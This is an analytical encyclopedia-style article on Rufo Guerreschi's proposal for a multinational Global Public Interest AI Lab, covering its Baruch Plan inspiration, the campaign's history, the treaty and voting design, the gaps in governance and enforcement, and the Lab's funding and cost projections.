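# Rufo Guerreschi's proposal for a multinational Global Public Interest AI Lab

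## What Guerreschi proposed and what became of it

The Global Public Interest AI Lab (the Lab) is a proposed laboratory that a group of states and AI companies would own jointly. It would build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, on the condition that people can control them. The Italian activist Rufo Guerreschi has promoted the idea since 2023, but the Lab has not been set up. Most of his pages use the name Global Public Benefit AI Lab instead, including the main description of the plan, the Trustless Computing Association's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*. The association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, a page from the spring of 2024, uses both names.

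Guerreschi founded the Trustless Computing Association, a Swiss non-profit, in 2014. The association focused on computer security before it turned to AI. It wanted an international body to certify systems that people could rely on without having to trust any single maker or government. The AI plan includes that project as one of its three parts.

### The problem and the three agencies

Guerreschi's argument starts from a race among a few companies to build ever more capable AI. The Trustless Computing Association's *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, which he wrote in mid-2024, treats these companies as proxies for two blocs of states led by the United States and China. The race can end badly in two ways. The companies may lose control of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, or they may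 keep control, which would give enormous power to the leaders and security agencies of whichever state hosts the winner. Better safety engineering helps prevent only the first outcome.

In *Why should leading AI labs join an open coalition*, the Trustless Computing Association's pitch to the companies, Guerreschi collected statements in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had called for some form of global governance. He argued that competition, funding needs and the interests of their home country would keep the companies from acting alone on those statements. He said a joint laboratory would let them keep developing frontier AI with less pressure to cut corners on safety.

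Guerreschi argues that an international organization should build AI as well as regulate it, because whoever defines the safety rules for AI also shapes who profits from it, far more than was the case with nuclear technology. States without a frontier AI industry would therefore distrust rules written by the states that lead in AI, and might not obey them. Through the Lab, states without that industry would get a share of the technology, its revenue and control over it in return for accepting a ban.

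The Lab would be one of three agencies of a new treaty organization, a body that states create through a treaty and whose powers the treaty defines. Guerreschi calls the campaign for it the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (the Initiative). The agencies are:

- an AI Safety Agency, to set worldwide safety standards and enforce a ban on dangerous AI;
- the Lab, to develop leading AI that people can control and to share the proceeds among member states and their citizens;
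- an IT Security Agency, to develop and certify trustworthy systems for controlling frontier AI and for confidential diplomacy.

### The Baruch Plan as a model

Guerreschi names several precedents for the Lab, including CERN (the European physics laboratory) and ITER (a multinational fusion reactor). The Trustless Computing Association ranks the Baruch Plan above these as "the most appropriate inspiration". The plan was a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority.

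The Baruch Plan grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. According to a history from Y-12, the American nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the report expressed doubt that inspecting and policing national programmes would work. It proposed instead an Atomic Development Authority that would own all fissile material, which is used to make nuclear bombs. Bernard Baruch, the US representative, presented a version of this proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. According to the encyclopedia.com article *Baruch Plan*, the Authority would control atomic energy from the mine onwards, and inspectors would investigate violations. It would also have the exclusive right to do research on atomic explosives, according to a declassified US paper in an online ICAAD collection.

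The Lab resembles the Authority in that an international body would do the sensitive work itself. But the Authority would have held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activity, while the Lab would aim for "leadership or co-leadership" in a field where private companies continue to operate.

On the Lab's page, Guerreschi describes the Baruch Plan as "nearly achieving its ambitious goals". The best evidence for this is that the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. But the commission could only make recommendations, and the decision lay with the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan was not adopted because the Soviet Union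 had a veto there.

The two sides had not been drawing closer, either. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that "neither side budged an inch" in the six months after Baruch's speech, and the plan was dead by early 1947. The Soviet counter-proposal would have outlawed atomic weapons and destroyed all stocks within three months of ratification, while keeping the Security Council veto over any system of control. The United States wanted the controls first and would not give up its bombs without them. American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto, but OSTI's *International control*, a US Energy Department history, records that they never considered concessions on the rest. So "nearly" is wrong, though Guerreschi is more accurate in other texts, and wrote in early 2026 simply that the plan failed.

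Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe give another reason to discount the ten votes in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which reviews the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about powerful technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical", as the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) puts it.

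Guerreschi blames the failure on the veto and proposes to avoid vetoes through a constituent assembly, a body of delegates who would write the new organization's founding rules by majority vote. The history only partly supports this explanation. The Soviet Union did insist on keeping its veto, but the two powers also disagreed about when each had to disarm, and a majority vote cannot settle such a disagreement if a state is free to stay out. Guerreschi accepts that the AI superpowers must eventually join, and wants their approval to come at the end of the process.

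The 1946 proposal also came from the only country that had the bomb, whereas a small non-governmental organization (NGO) proposed the Lab. To show that an NGO's proposal can succeed, Guerreschi (2024), in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, pointed to the International Criminal Court. An NGO and a small state, Trinidad and Tobago, started a campaign for the court that grew to 1,600 NGOs and led to 124 signatory states. The court is an encouraging precedent for small states but a poor one for superpowers, since neither the United States nor China is a member.

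### From the first presentation to the Coalition

Guerreschi first presented the proposal on 28 June 2023, at a public UN event of the Community of Democracies, a grouping of 40 states. The Trustless Computing Association's *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* followed in October 2023 with a written sketch. It described three separate organizations, including a "Global AI Lab", but the proposal later made them agencies of a single organization. Under the sketch's timetable, conferences in Geneva in March 2024 would start the process, a critical mass of states would agree on election rules by the end of that year, and the constituent assembly would sit for two months in 2025.

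By April 2024, Guerreschi was conceding defeat in a Trustless Computing Association post titled *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger*. Seven states and three of the top five US AI labs had shown some interest, Guerreschi wrote, but only one small state, which the post does not name, had agreed to take part. Guerreschi asked "how can you have a summit without states?" and postponed the Geneva summit, by then scheduled for 12 and 13 June.

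On 23 April 2024, the Trustless Computing Association published the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, which invited states to begin drafting a treaty. The call lists forty individuals but no governments. Among them are Guerreschi, the former Italian defence minister Elisabetta Trenta and Richard Falk, an emeritus professor at Princeton. On 12 June, in place of the planned summit, a preparatory meeting took place online and in person alongside the G7 summit in Italy. According to the Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit was held along the G7 Summit in Italy*, the speakers included Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, and Muhammadou Kah, Gambia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva and an adviser to the Association.

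In July 2024, Guerreschi's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* presented an alliance of NGOs, which states would join later, to carry the Initiative forward. Guerreschi's own pages give different launch dates for the Coalition. The Trustless Computing Association's *Partners* gives 1 July 2024, while a later post gives 18 December. Members include the World Federalist Movement, which convened the NGO campaign for the International Criminal Court, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. PauseAI confirms its membership in *CBPAI*.

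The date of the Geneva summit changed repeatedly. After June 2024, Guerreschi planned it for November, and around the turn of the year he moved it to the spring of 2025. There is no sign that it took place. The progress updates he posted in 2026 cover an American tour and a roundtable in Washington, but no summit in Geneva.

### The support that Guerreschi claimed

The pages from spring 2024 describe more interest in the proposal than the admission of defeat suggests. Guerreschi reported consultations in March 2024 with the UN missions in Geneva of four African and South American states, three of them at ambassador level. By his figures, the four states had a combined 120 million people and $130 billion in sovereign wealth funds. He also reported that in early April the ambassador of "one of the largest" regional intergovernmental organizations had sent a formal letter expressing interest.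 The Trustless Computing Association reports preliminary interest from two EU member states, and discussions since December 2023 with three of the top five AI labs and an association of Chinese cloud and AI providers.

Guerreschi is the only source for these claims. The pages don't name the states or companies, and there is no known public confirmation from any of them. The claims may well be accurate, because missions and policy staff take many meetings. But they don't cover how the meetings ended, and the April 2024 post is a better source for that.

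### The turn to Washington

At the start of 2025, Guerreschi still wanted a broad group of states to write the treaty. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 January, Guerreschi (2025) wrote that "we can't rely" on China and the United States to define it. He argued that outsiders could not judge the progress of talks between the two until a text came out, and that other states would refuse strict bans and oversight they had not helped to write.

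However, the superpowers were already near the centre of the plan. *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, a funding application Guerreschi wrote at about the same time, listed persuading heads of state, "especially of China and the US", as its first goal. A group of smaller states came second and the Lab third. The application, which raised no money, put the Lab's funding at "several hundred billion dollars", up from at least $15 billion in the 2024 pages.

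By September 2025 the campaign was trying to persuade the people around Donald Trump, hoping that he would lead a treaty together with Xi Jinping. In early 2026, Guerreschi argued in *Persuading Trump of a proper US-China-led AI treaty* that even a perfect treaty among 100 nations would not matter without the two superpowers. Xi had already called for global AI governance, he reasoned, so Trump was the one who still had to be persuaded. Guerreschi still promised a better way of making treaties, but did not explain there why smaller states would now accept a text that two leaders had shaped.

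Guerreschi's aim changed along with his method. In 2024 he wanted the Lab to run a research programme on safe superintelligence, and he left open that the treaty organization might one day decide to release a superintelligence. The 2026 essay requires, at a minimum, that the treaty "reliably prevents" superintelligence.

Readers on LessWrong were doubtful. One argued that Trump's record of rejecting treaties makes him likely to reject more, and that a surprise is by definition unlikely. Another liked the idea enough to plan a donation, but worried that the campaigners were "odd and not-well-connected" and so ill-suited to persuading powerful people. Guerreschi replied by citing his wealthy upbringing, his contacts near Trump's Florida residence and at the Vatican, and a US tour in October 2025 that produced more than 85 contacts, 23 of them officials at AI labs. These contacts show access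 to staff, but not yet influence on anyone who makes decisions.

The campaign's main product is the Strategic Memo, a 356-page study of the people who might sway Trump on AI, among them J.D. Vance, Steve Bannon, Sam Altman and Pope Leo XIV. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI published version 2.6 in December 2025 and version 2.9 in August 2026. In September 2026 it held its first roundtable in Washington, then turned the roundtable series into private consultations on what a treaty led by the United States and China would contain. On its page at Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, the Coalition reports "working channels" to four of the twelve power brokers it has singled out.

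US policy has not moved nearly that far. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China. This would be cooperation between the right two countries, but on a far smaller matter than a ban or a shared laboratory.

The Coalition does all this on very little money. In 2024 it relied on volunteers; the Association had earlier received modest sums from EU agencies, according to the Trustless Computing Association's *Funding*. The Coalition says it has raised $70,000 since then: $60,000 in February 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds AI safety work, and $10,000 that October from a single donor. That total excludes another $45,000 from the same fund, which Guerreschi reported in mid-2026 that he had been notified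 of. The Coalition spends about $7,500 a month. It is asking for $30,000 to cover the next 90 days and seeking about $800,000 to cover 18 months, which would raise its monthly budget roughly sixfold.

The Lab does not appear on the Coalition's current Manifund page or in Guerreschi's essay of early 2026. It is also absent from *The ASI Race* (2026), the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI's draft programme for a symposium in Rome on a US-China treaty and the Vatican's part in it.

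## How states would create and govern the Lab

No government has proposed Guerreschi's treaty, so his plan begins with a procedure for writing one. A few states would agree on rules for electing a constituent assembly, which would write the charter of the organization that would own the Lab. Guerreschi describes this assembly in more detail than he does the Lab's management.

### The treaty route

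About seven "globally diverse" states would first meet in Geneva to settle the assembly's mandate and the rules for electing it. According to *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, the first private AI companies to join would also help set these rules, and so would help design the body that decides how to regulate them. Dozens of other states would then join, and the assembly would sit for about two months.

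The delegates would negotiate over a single draft charter and adopt it by a majority or supermajority. In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention lead to the governance we need?*, Guerreschi and Savio proposed that the charter become binding once 65% of the participating states ratify it. According to the Trustless Computing Association, the new organization would form a caucus in the UN General Assembly and later ask the Assembly to admit it to the UN system, while keeping full control over its own governance. This route avoids the Security Council, where the Baruch Plan failed, and goes through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

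Guerreschi and Savio do not explain what happens to participants that refuse to ratify. Under international law a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a majority could go ahead without the others but could not bind them. In *A UN-blessed but democratic world constituent assembly?*, Guerreschi sketched a stricter version in which citizens would approve the assembly's rules by referendum, and their state would then have to accept whatever treaty the assembly wrote. The other members would impose severe economic penalties on a state that broke the treaty or left within ten years. This would discourage members from leaving, but governments would have to commit to the treaty before it was written.

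### The American precedent

Guerreschi models this route on the making of the US Constitution. In March 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already called a global version of the Constitutional Convention his "platonic ideal" for governing AI.

In Guerreschi's account, two American states invited three more to a meeting at Annapolis in 1786, and the five arranged the Philadelphia convention of 1787. The state delegations there approved a constitution by simple majority, and it came into force once nine of the thirteen state legislatures ratified it.

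The outline of this history is right, but some details are wrong. Virginia alone called the Annapolis meeting, and it invited every state. Delegates from only five arrived in time, too few to do much more than call for a larger convention. The Philadelphia convention lasted nearly four months, not two. Specially elected conventions ratified the constitution, rather than the state legislatures, which stood to lose power under it. *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* also puts Annapolis nine years after the states' first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, took effect. The Articles took effect in 1781, five years before the meeting. The Initiative's main page states that all thirteen states had ratified by 1789, but Rhode Island did not ratify until May 1790, the year given in the open call from the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative.

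Most of these errors are harmless, but the one about Annapolis matters more. Large states, including Virginia, the most populous, led the American process from the start, whereas Guerreschi wants small and medium states to begin and the superpowers to join later.

The precedent does support him on vetoes. The Articles of Confederation required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment, and single states had twice blocked a federal tax on imports. The Philadelphia convention set that rule aside and let nine states go ahead without the rest. Guerreschi and Savio's 65% threshold would also have required nine states, since 65% of thirteen is 8.45.

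But the nine states could put pressure on the rest. In May 1790 the US Senate voted to cut off trade with Rhode Island, which ratified the Constitution later that month. Seven states without a frontier AI industry could not put that kind of pressure on the United States or China.

The American states also had far more in common than today's states. They had just fought a war together and owed its debts jointly, they already sent delegates to one Congress, and most of their people shared a language and a legal tradition. None was strong enough to feel safe alone. The United States and China each have an AI industry and see the other as the main threat. Guerreschi has also cited the Swiss federation as a precedent, but the Swiss constitution of 1848 followed a civil war in which most cantons defeated a breakaway league.

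As a fallback, Guerreschi and Savio argue that even if the superpowers stay out, a group of states with a common charter would have more leverage over them in trade and safety negotiations. This argument depends less on the analogy. The outcome is more plausible than a repeat of 1787, though it would not produce a worldwide ban on dangerous AI.

### Votes in the assembly

Votes in the AI assembly would depend mainly on population and GDP, whereas at Philadelphia each state had one vote. The weight of GDP would fall to zero as the organization brought literacy and internet access to nearly everyone in its member states. Guerreschi justifies the starting weights by pointing to the unequal power of states and the three billion people who cannot read or are offline. He argues in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* that the resulting balance would resemble the Baruch Plan's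 governing body, in which five great powers would have held permanent seats alongside six elected states, with no vetoes.

He gives no formula for the weights. As an illustration, suppose that Brazil, Germany and Nigeria were the only members, and that each state's share of the votes was the average of its share of the group's population and its share of the group's GDP:

*share of votes = ½ × share of population + ½ × share of GDP*

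With rounded figures for 2024, the votes would change as follows once GDP no longer counted.

| State | Population | GDP | Votes at the start | Votes without GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 212 million | $2.2 trillion | 35% | 40% |
| Germany | 84 million | $4.7 trillion | 41% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 233 million | $0.24 trillion | 24% | 44% |

Nigeria gains the most, and Germany goes from the largest vote to the smallest. A rich state would have to ratify a charter that takes away more than half of its votes over time, while probably paying a large share of the costs.

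The same formula causes a bigger problem with the superpowers. If every country joined, the United States would start with about 15% of the votes and end with about 4%. China would stay at about 17%, because its shares of world population and world GDP are nearly equal. The US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, would be very unlikely to accept this.

Guerreschi proposes giving the superpowers extra votes, but he has not settled how many or for how long. He and Savio suggested "moderately higher" decision-making power. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, an entry in a competition run by an AI-risk non-profit, proposed "substantial" extra weight. The Initiative's main page offers only temporary voting advantages to superpowers that join early, which would delay the American loss of votes but not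 prevent it.

Citizens of the participating states would directly elect 20% of the delegates under uniform rules, and a random draw would pick another 5%. Governments would presumably choose the remaining 75%. Uniform elections would be hard to arrange because some of the states Guerreschi hopes to include do not hold competitive elections. Chinese voters, for example, do not directly elect their national legislature.

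The United States and China could join at any stage, but the organization would suspend the participation of whichever joined first until the other joined. In October 2023 the Trustless Computing Association planned to apply the same condition to the G7, a group of rich democracies, and the G77, a much larger group of developing countries. The rule would stop the organization from becoming one superpower's bloc. But it would also let either superpower keep the other out by not joining, which is a form of the veto that Guerreschi wants to avoid.

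### The Lab and its sister agencies

The Lab's two sister agencies would have power over its competitors. The AI Safety Agency's ban would cover developing, training, deploying or researching dangerous AI anywhere in the world. The plan's first version, in *Harnessing AI Risk* (Guerreschi, 2023), would have banned such work "outside" the Lab and extended surveillance to advanced AI researchers and all sizable data centres, with help from intelligence services.

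The IT Security Agency would certify control systems, including the software that monitors a model while it runs. Makers of any high-risk AI that remained legal would have to use certified systems. The agency would take over a certification body that the Trustless Computing Association launched in Geneva in 2021. In 2023 Guerreschi estimated that its first systems would cost less than 100 million Swiss francs and take under two years to build.

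The Lab's rivals would therefore need approval from agencies of the organization that owns the Lab. The Trustless Computing Association also lists "compliance certifications" among the Lab's sources of revenue, without explaining what the Lab would certify or why the other two agencies would not do it. The states that vote on bans would receive dividends from the Lab, so they would profit if the organization was stricter with the Lab's competitors than with the Lab.

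Guerreschi combines these functions on purpose, because states would get a share in the Lab in return for accepting the bans. The history of the US Atomic Energy Commission suggests that the combination is hard to sustain. From 1954, American law required the commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from the staff who promoted reactors, but both still answered to the same commissioners.

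This did not satisfy the critics, who thought the safety rules were too lenient. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the government's own nuclear laboratories questioned the commission's standards for emergency cooling. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Guerreschi's organization would resemble the commission after 1961, with separate agencies under one governing body. It would have a stronger motive than the commission to favour its own operations, because the commission did not depend on profits from selling electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a more favourable precedent for his proposal. It has promoted nuclear energy and inspected nuclear sites since 1957, and its members have not split it into separate bodies. But the IAEA does not sell reactors in competition with the firms and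 states it deals with.

The Initiative promises "effective checks and balances" between the agencies, but it describes no mechanism for them, such as a separate budget for the Safety Agency or a court where rival companies could appeal. The 2023 version was better because it made the three bodies separate organizations so that they could check one another, although they would still have shared a governance framework.

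### Control inside the Lab

Member states would run the Lab jointly. AI companies would be partners that contribute technology and staff and bring the results to market. They could continue to develop and sell their own models within safety limits. The Association also promises citizens a direct share of control but does not explain how they would exercise it.

The first seven states and AI labs to join would receive "significant, though temporary" economic advantages and decision-making privileges as a reward for taking the risk of going first. The Association does not define these privileges, say when they would end, or make clear whether there would be seven places in all or seven for each group. The privileges are hard to reconcile with the promise that everyone can join on equal terms and, where they give companies decision-making power, with the promise that states will manage the Lab.

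The offer to early investors has a similar problem. The Association sought initial investments of $50,000 to $300,000 and promised the investors "decision-making influence", though it also proposed non-voting shares to limit the power of private money.

The Association wants nearly all critical software to be open source, with proof that the code running on a server matches the published version. Components that would be dangerous if they spread would stay secret, such as the weights of very powerful models (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). For these it proposes "translucent" oversight, in which independent researchers and experts chosen by member states inspect them under controlled conditions. This arrangement is based on the parliamentary committees that review the work of intelligence services.

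This is a reasonable compromise between publishing everything and trusting the Lab's staff, but such committees depend on the cooperation of the agencies they oversee. In 2014, the CIA's inspector general found that CIA officers had improperly gained access to files of the Senate committee investigating the agency. The Association promises stronger safeguards against abuse than national committees have, but it does not say who would select the reviewers or whether they could stop a project or publish a warning.

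The proposal also does not specify the Lab's own voting rules. The population and GDP weights apply to the assembly that writes the charter. Guerreschi does not say whether they would also apply to the Lab's governing body, who would appoint the Lab's director, or how large a majority would have to approve the release of a new model. The assembly could settle these questions, but a government would want to know the answers before deciding whether to join.

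The proposal's largest gap is enforcement against non-members. The ban is supposed to apply worldwide, but the treaty would bind only its members. In 2023 Guerreschi proposed severe embargoes on states or firms that develop dangerous AI, "or even surgical joint military action". The main 2024 descriptions of the Initiative and the Lab include neither measure. Under the written sketch of October 2023, a few key nations, companies and intelligence agencies could temporarily enforce urgent safety measures. This might work faster than an assembly, but it would return power to the small group that the assembly is supposed to replace.

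### Acceptable risk and superintelligence

The Lab would build only AI that people can control. *Harnessing AI Risk* treated AI as controllable only if the estimated risk of human extinction or severe catastrophe, from loss of control or from malicious people in control, was below one in a million.

The wording doesn't make clear whether this limit applies to a year or a century. A risk of one in a million each year adds up to about one in 10,000 over a hundred years. Guerreschi compared the limit to the chance of a supervolcano eruption, which suggests he meant the looser, yearly limit, since the US Geological Survey estimates that chance at about one in 730,000 per year for Yellowstone. He gave no method for estimating so small a risk for a new kind of AI.

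The later submittal replaced the fixed number with a political decision. One of the organization's first tasks would be to define "safe AGI" and regularly update the definition. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human ability across most tasks. The definition would specify how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, because perfect safety may be impossible to prove. The organization might also take exclusive control of one or a few of the most capable systems. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative accepted that this could make the organization a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making body at the top of the world order. It hoped that periodic constitutional conventions and other checks would keep the organization democratic.

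Under the 2024 plan, the organization could also decide to give up control. It might "substantially relax" its safety requirements or deliberately release a superintelligence, after wide consultation, if it judged this best for humanity. Guerreschi said this could follow from progress in making AI safe, or from a growing risk that someone else would release a more dangerous superintelligence first. He blames the latter reasoning for the current race between companies. The plan requires no special majority, even though the decision could be irreversible and would affect people in countries with no vote.

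By the end of 2025 Guerreschi was asking for stricter terms. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI says its Strategic Memo from that December includes enforcement mechanisms to prevent both superintelligence and authoritarian rule. In his early 2026 essay, Guerreschi made preventing superintelligence a minimum condition. He acknowledged that many people fear a treaty that would completely shut out the benefits of superintelligence, but he did not say whether his own ban could ever end.

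A ban with a condition for ending it would bring the two positions closer together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes halting dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while people keep access to today's safe applications. Like Guerreschi's 2024 plan, the agreement would leave open the possibility of superintelligence. But under Guerreschi's plan, the states deciding whether to lift the limits would also own a laboratory that could profit from lifting them.

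## How the Lab would get money, company partners, chips and staff

The Lab would start with at least $15 billion, most of it from investors and lenders rather than government budgets. The plan relies mainly on project finance, in which lenders and investors fund a single project and recover their money from its revenue. The Trustless Computing Association calls the $15 billion an "initial endowment", although an endowment does not have to be repaid.

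### From advance purchases to revenue

In the short term, the Trustless Computing Association expected to rely on donations, early investments in the Lab and membership fees from participating states. The Lab would then need states and firms to buy licences in advance (pre-licensing) or pay for the development of technology not yet on the market (pre-commercial procurement). Once it had these contracts, it would seek money from sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and private investors to pay for chips, data centres and staff. It would repay these funds and investors from its sales.

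Governments would therefore take part mainly as customers and investors. The plan mentions membership fees only for the early phase and does not require annual dues like those CERN's members pay. This might make it easier to persuade a finance ministry to join, but a government that promises to buy from the Lab still takes on a liability. Suppose lenders charged 8% interest and wanted the first $15 billion back in equal instalments over five years, since AI chips go out of date quickly. The Lab would owe them about $3.8 billion a year, or about $540 million for each of seven founding states, before paying for electricity or salaries.

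The Lab would earn money by licensing its technology and back-end services, renting out its computing infrastructure, selling services directly, and charging fees for compliance certificates. The Association gives no sales forecast for any of these. Renting out infrastructure looks doubtful, because a laboratory trying to lead in AI would need nearly all its chips for its own work. Charging for certificates raises the conflict between selling AI and regulating it.

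Anthropic, a leading AI company, already issues non-voting shares of the kind the Association proposes. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for a planned stock market listing, describes a class of shares with the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no votes. Strategic business partners hold most of them. So large investors will accept such shares, at least from a company whose sales are growing fast. But a laboratory that needs far more money every year has to keep its investors happy even if they can't vote.

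Project finance may not suit a laboratory with no track record. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that early public AI projects such as national data centres offer little commercial incentive and need patient, low-risk money, such as sovereign loans and grants. Finance that depends on performance may become viable later, once a project has clear milestones and some sign of revenue.

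Guerreschi answers that generative AI already works and sells, unlike the fusion power that ITER is pursuing. That is a fair point, and lenders have shown large-scale interest in AI hardware. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*, an investor newsletter from June 2026, described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a special-purpose company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment Pulse could not confirm that the deal had closed. The structure is close to project finance, but the lenders would have had a customer with large revenues, and the chip company Broadcom would have covered some of the risk that the chips lost value. The Lab would start without large revenues or that kind of backing. Member states could guarantee its loans instead, but taxpayers would then carry the risk that project finance normally leaves with investors.

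### Testing the $15 billion

The figure dates from 2024. The Association expected the cost of leading training runs, the long computations that produce a model, to grow five to ten times a year. It wrote that US companies had announced billion-dollar runs for 2024 and would probably follow them with ten-billion-dollar runs in 2025. The Lab's funding would have to grow at the same rate unless much more efficient methods appeared. The Association also expected the Lab to become financially independent within three to four years.

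If *g* is the yearly growth factor, the sum after *n* years is:

*funding = $15 billion × gⁿ*

The table applies the plan's lowest and highest rates. It also applies training cost growth of 3.5 times a year, an estimate from the research group Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Time | 3.5 times a year | 5 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $15 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
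| After one year | $53 billion | $75 billion | $150 billion |
| After two years | $184 billion | $375 billion | $1,500 billion |
| After three years | $643 billion | $1,875 billion | $15,000 billion |

The Lab might first support itself after three years. At the plan's own rates, it would then need revenue of $1.9 trillion to $15 trillion a year. The higher figure is about half the annual output of the United States.

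On Guerreschi's own assumptions, a small founding group could afford to open the Lab but not to keep it at the frontier. The first payment would have taken about 12% of the $130 billion in sovereign funds held by the four states whose UN missions he says he consulted. A year later the Lab would have needed between 58% and 115% of those funds, and after two years between 27% and 107% of the four states' combined yearly GDP, which he puts at $1.4 trillion.

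Training costs have grown more slowly than he assumed. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that they were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, well below the plan's range, and its current estimate is still below that range. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data on the most expensive known training run. The record cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, roughly doubling each year, and stood at hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. These estimates are uncertain, partly because companies disclose little about their largest runs, but they show no sign of the ten-billion-dollar runs that the Association expected for 2025.

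However, a training run is only a small part of what a leading company spends. It also pays for experiments, failed attempts, staff and the computing power that serves customers. With these costs included, $15 billion was a sensible opening figure in 2024 but is too small now. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion for 2025, which implies costs of about $9.7 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in three months. At that rate, $15 billion would last about four and a half months.

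OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling each year, and the company committed about $50 billion to it for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If the Lab had opened in 2024, the plan's growth rates would have required at least $375 billion in 2026, more than seven times OpenAI's commitment.

To match these two companies today, a new laboratory would need roughly $40 billion to $50 billion for computing in its first year and, if the trend continues, $120 billion to $200 billion in its second. The later target of "several hundred billion dollars" set by the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI was therefore much more realistic. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $448 billion of that is to be spent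 before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

The Lab would also face a delay, because a one-gigawatt AI data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that one costs $38 billion up front, and the Lab's opening funds would cover two-fifths of that. The Lab would have to rent computing until its data centre was ready, and Anthropic blames its own return to an operating loss mainly on the high price of short-term computing.

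Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue for a cheaper route, in which mid-sized AI powers would run a joint programme without trying to match American spending. They cite China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. They estimate that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. On these figures, $15 billion would still buy a large cluster and several runs. But they assumed that the cost of the leading run would grow 2.4 times a year. At Epoch AI's newer rate of 3.5 times a year, a single run in 2028 would cost about $21 billion.

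Anthropic's finances are the best evidence for Guerreschi's funding model, because they show that sales can pay for most of this growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. So it reached the frontier on a net total of about $10 billion of investors' money, which is less than the Lab's opening fund. It also made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, five years after its founding, but lost $567 million in the third. A laboratory can come close to covering its costs from sales if its models are among the best in the world and customers want them, though Anthropic started when the frontier was cheap to reach.

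The Lab's advance contracts would give it steadier income than Anthropic has, since Rubio-Licht reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments. But the contracts would shift the risk to the buyers. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A state that fixed a price for several years would probably overpay, and it would also get a worse product if the Lab fell behind.

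### The offer to AI companies

A company that joined would have two roles. As an "innovation partner", it would contribute staff and part of its intellectual property in return for a share of the Lab's revenue, which the advance contracts would secure. As a "go-to-market partner", it would have permanent access to the Lab's models, infrastructure and intellectual property. The Association does not say how large the revenue share would be or how the Lab would value each company's contribution.

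In the Trustless Computing Association's pitch to the companies, Guerreschi attributes three goals to Anthropic: to stay close enough to the frontier to matter, to prevent accidents and misuse, and to see control of the most powerful AI spread democratically. He says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly share these goals. Under competition, the first goal conflicts with the other two, because a company that slows down for safety may lose its place at the frontier. Guerreschi expects that a joint laboratory would let the companies pursue all three goals without having to choose between them.

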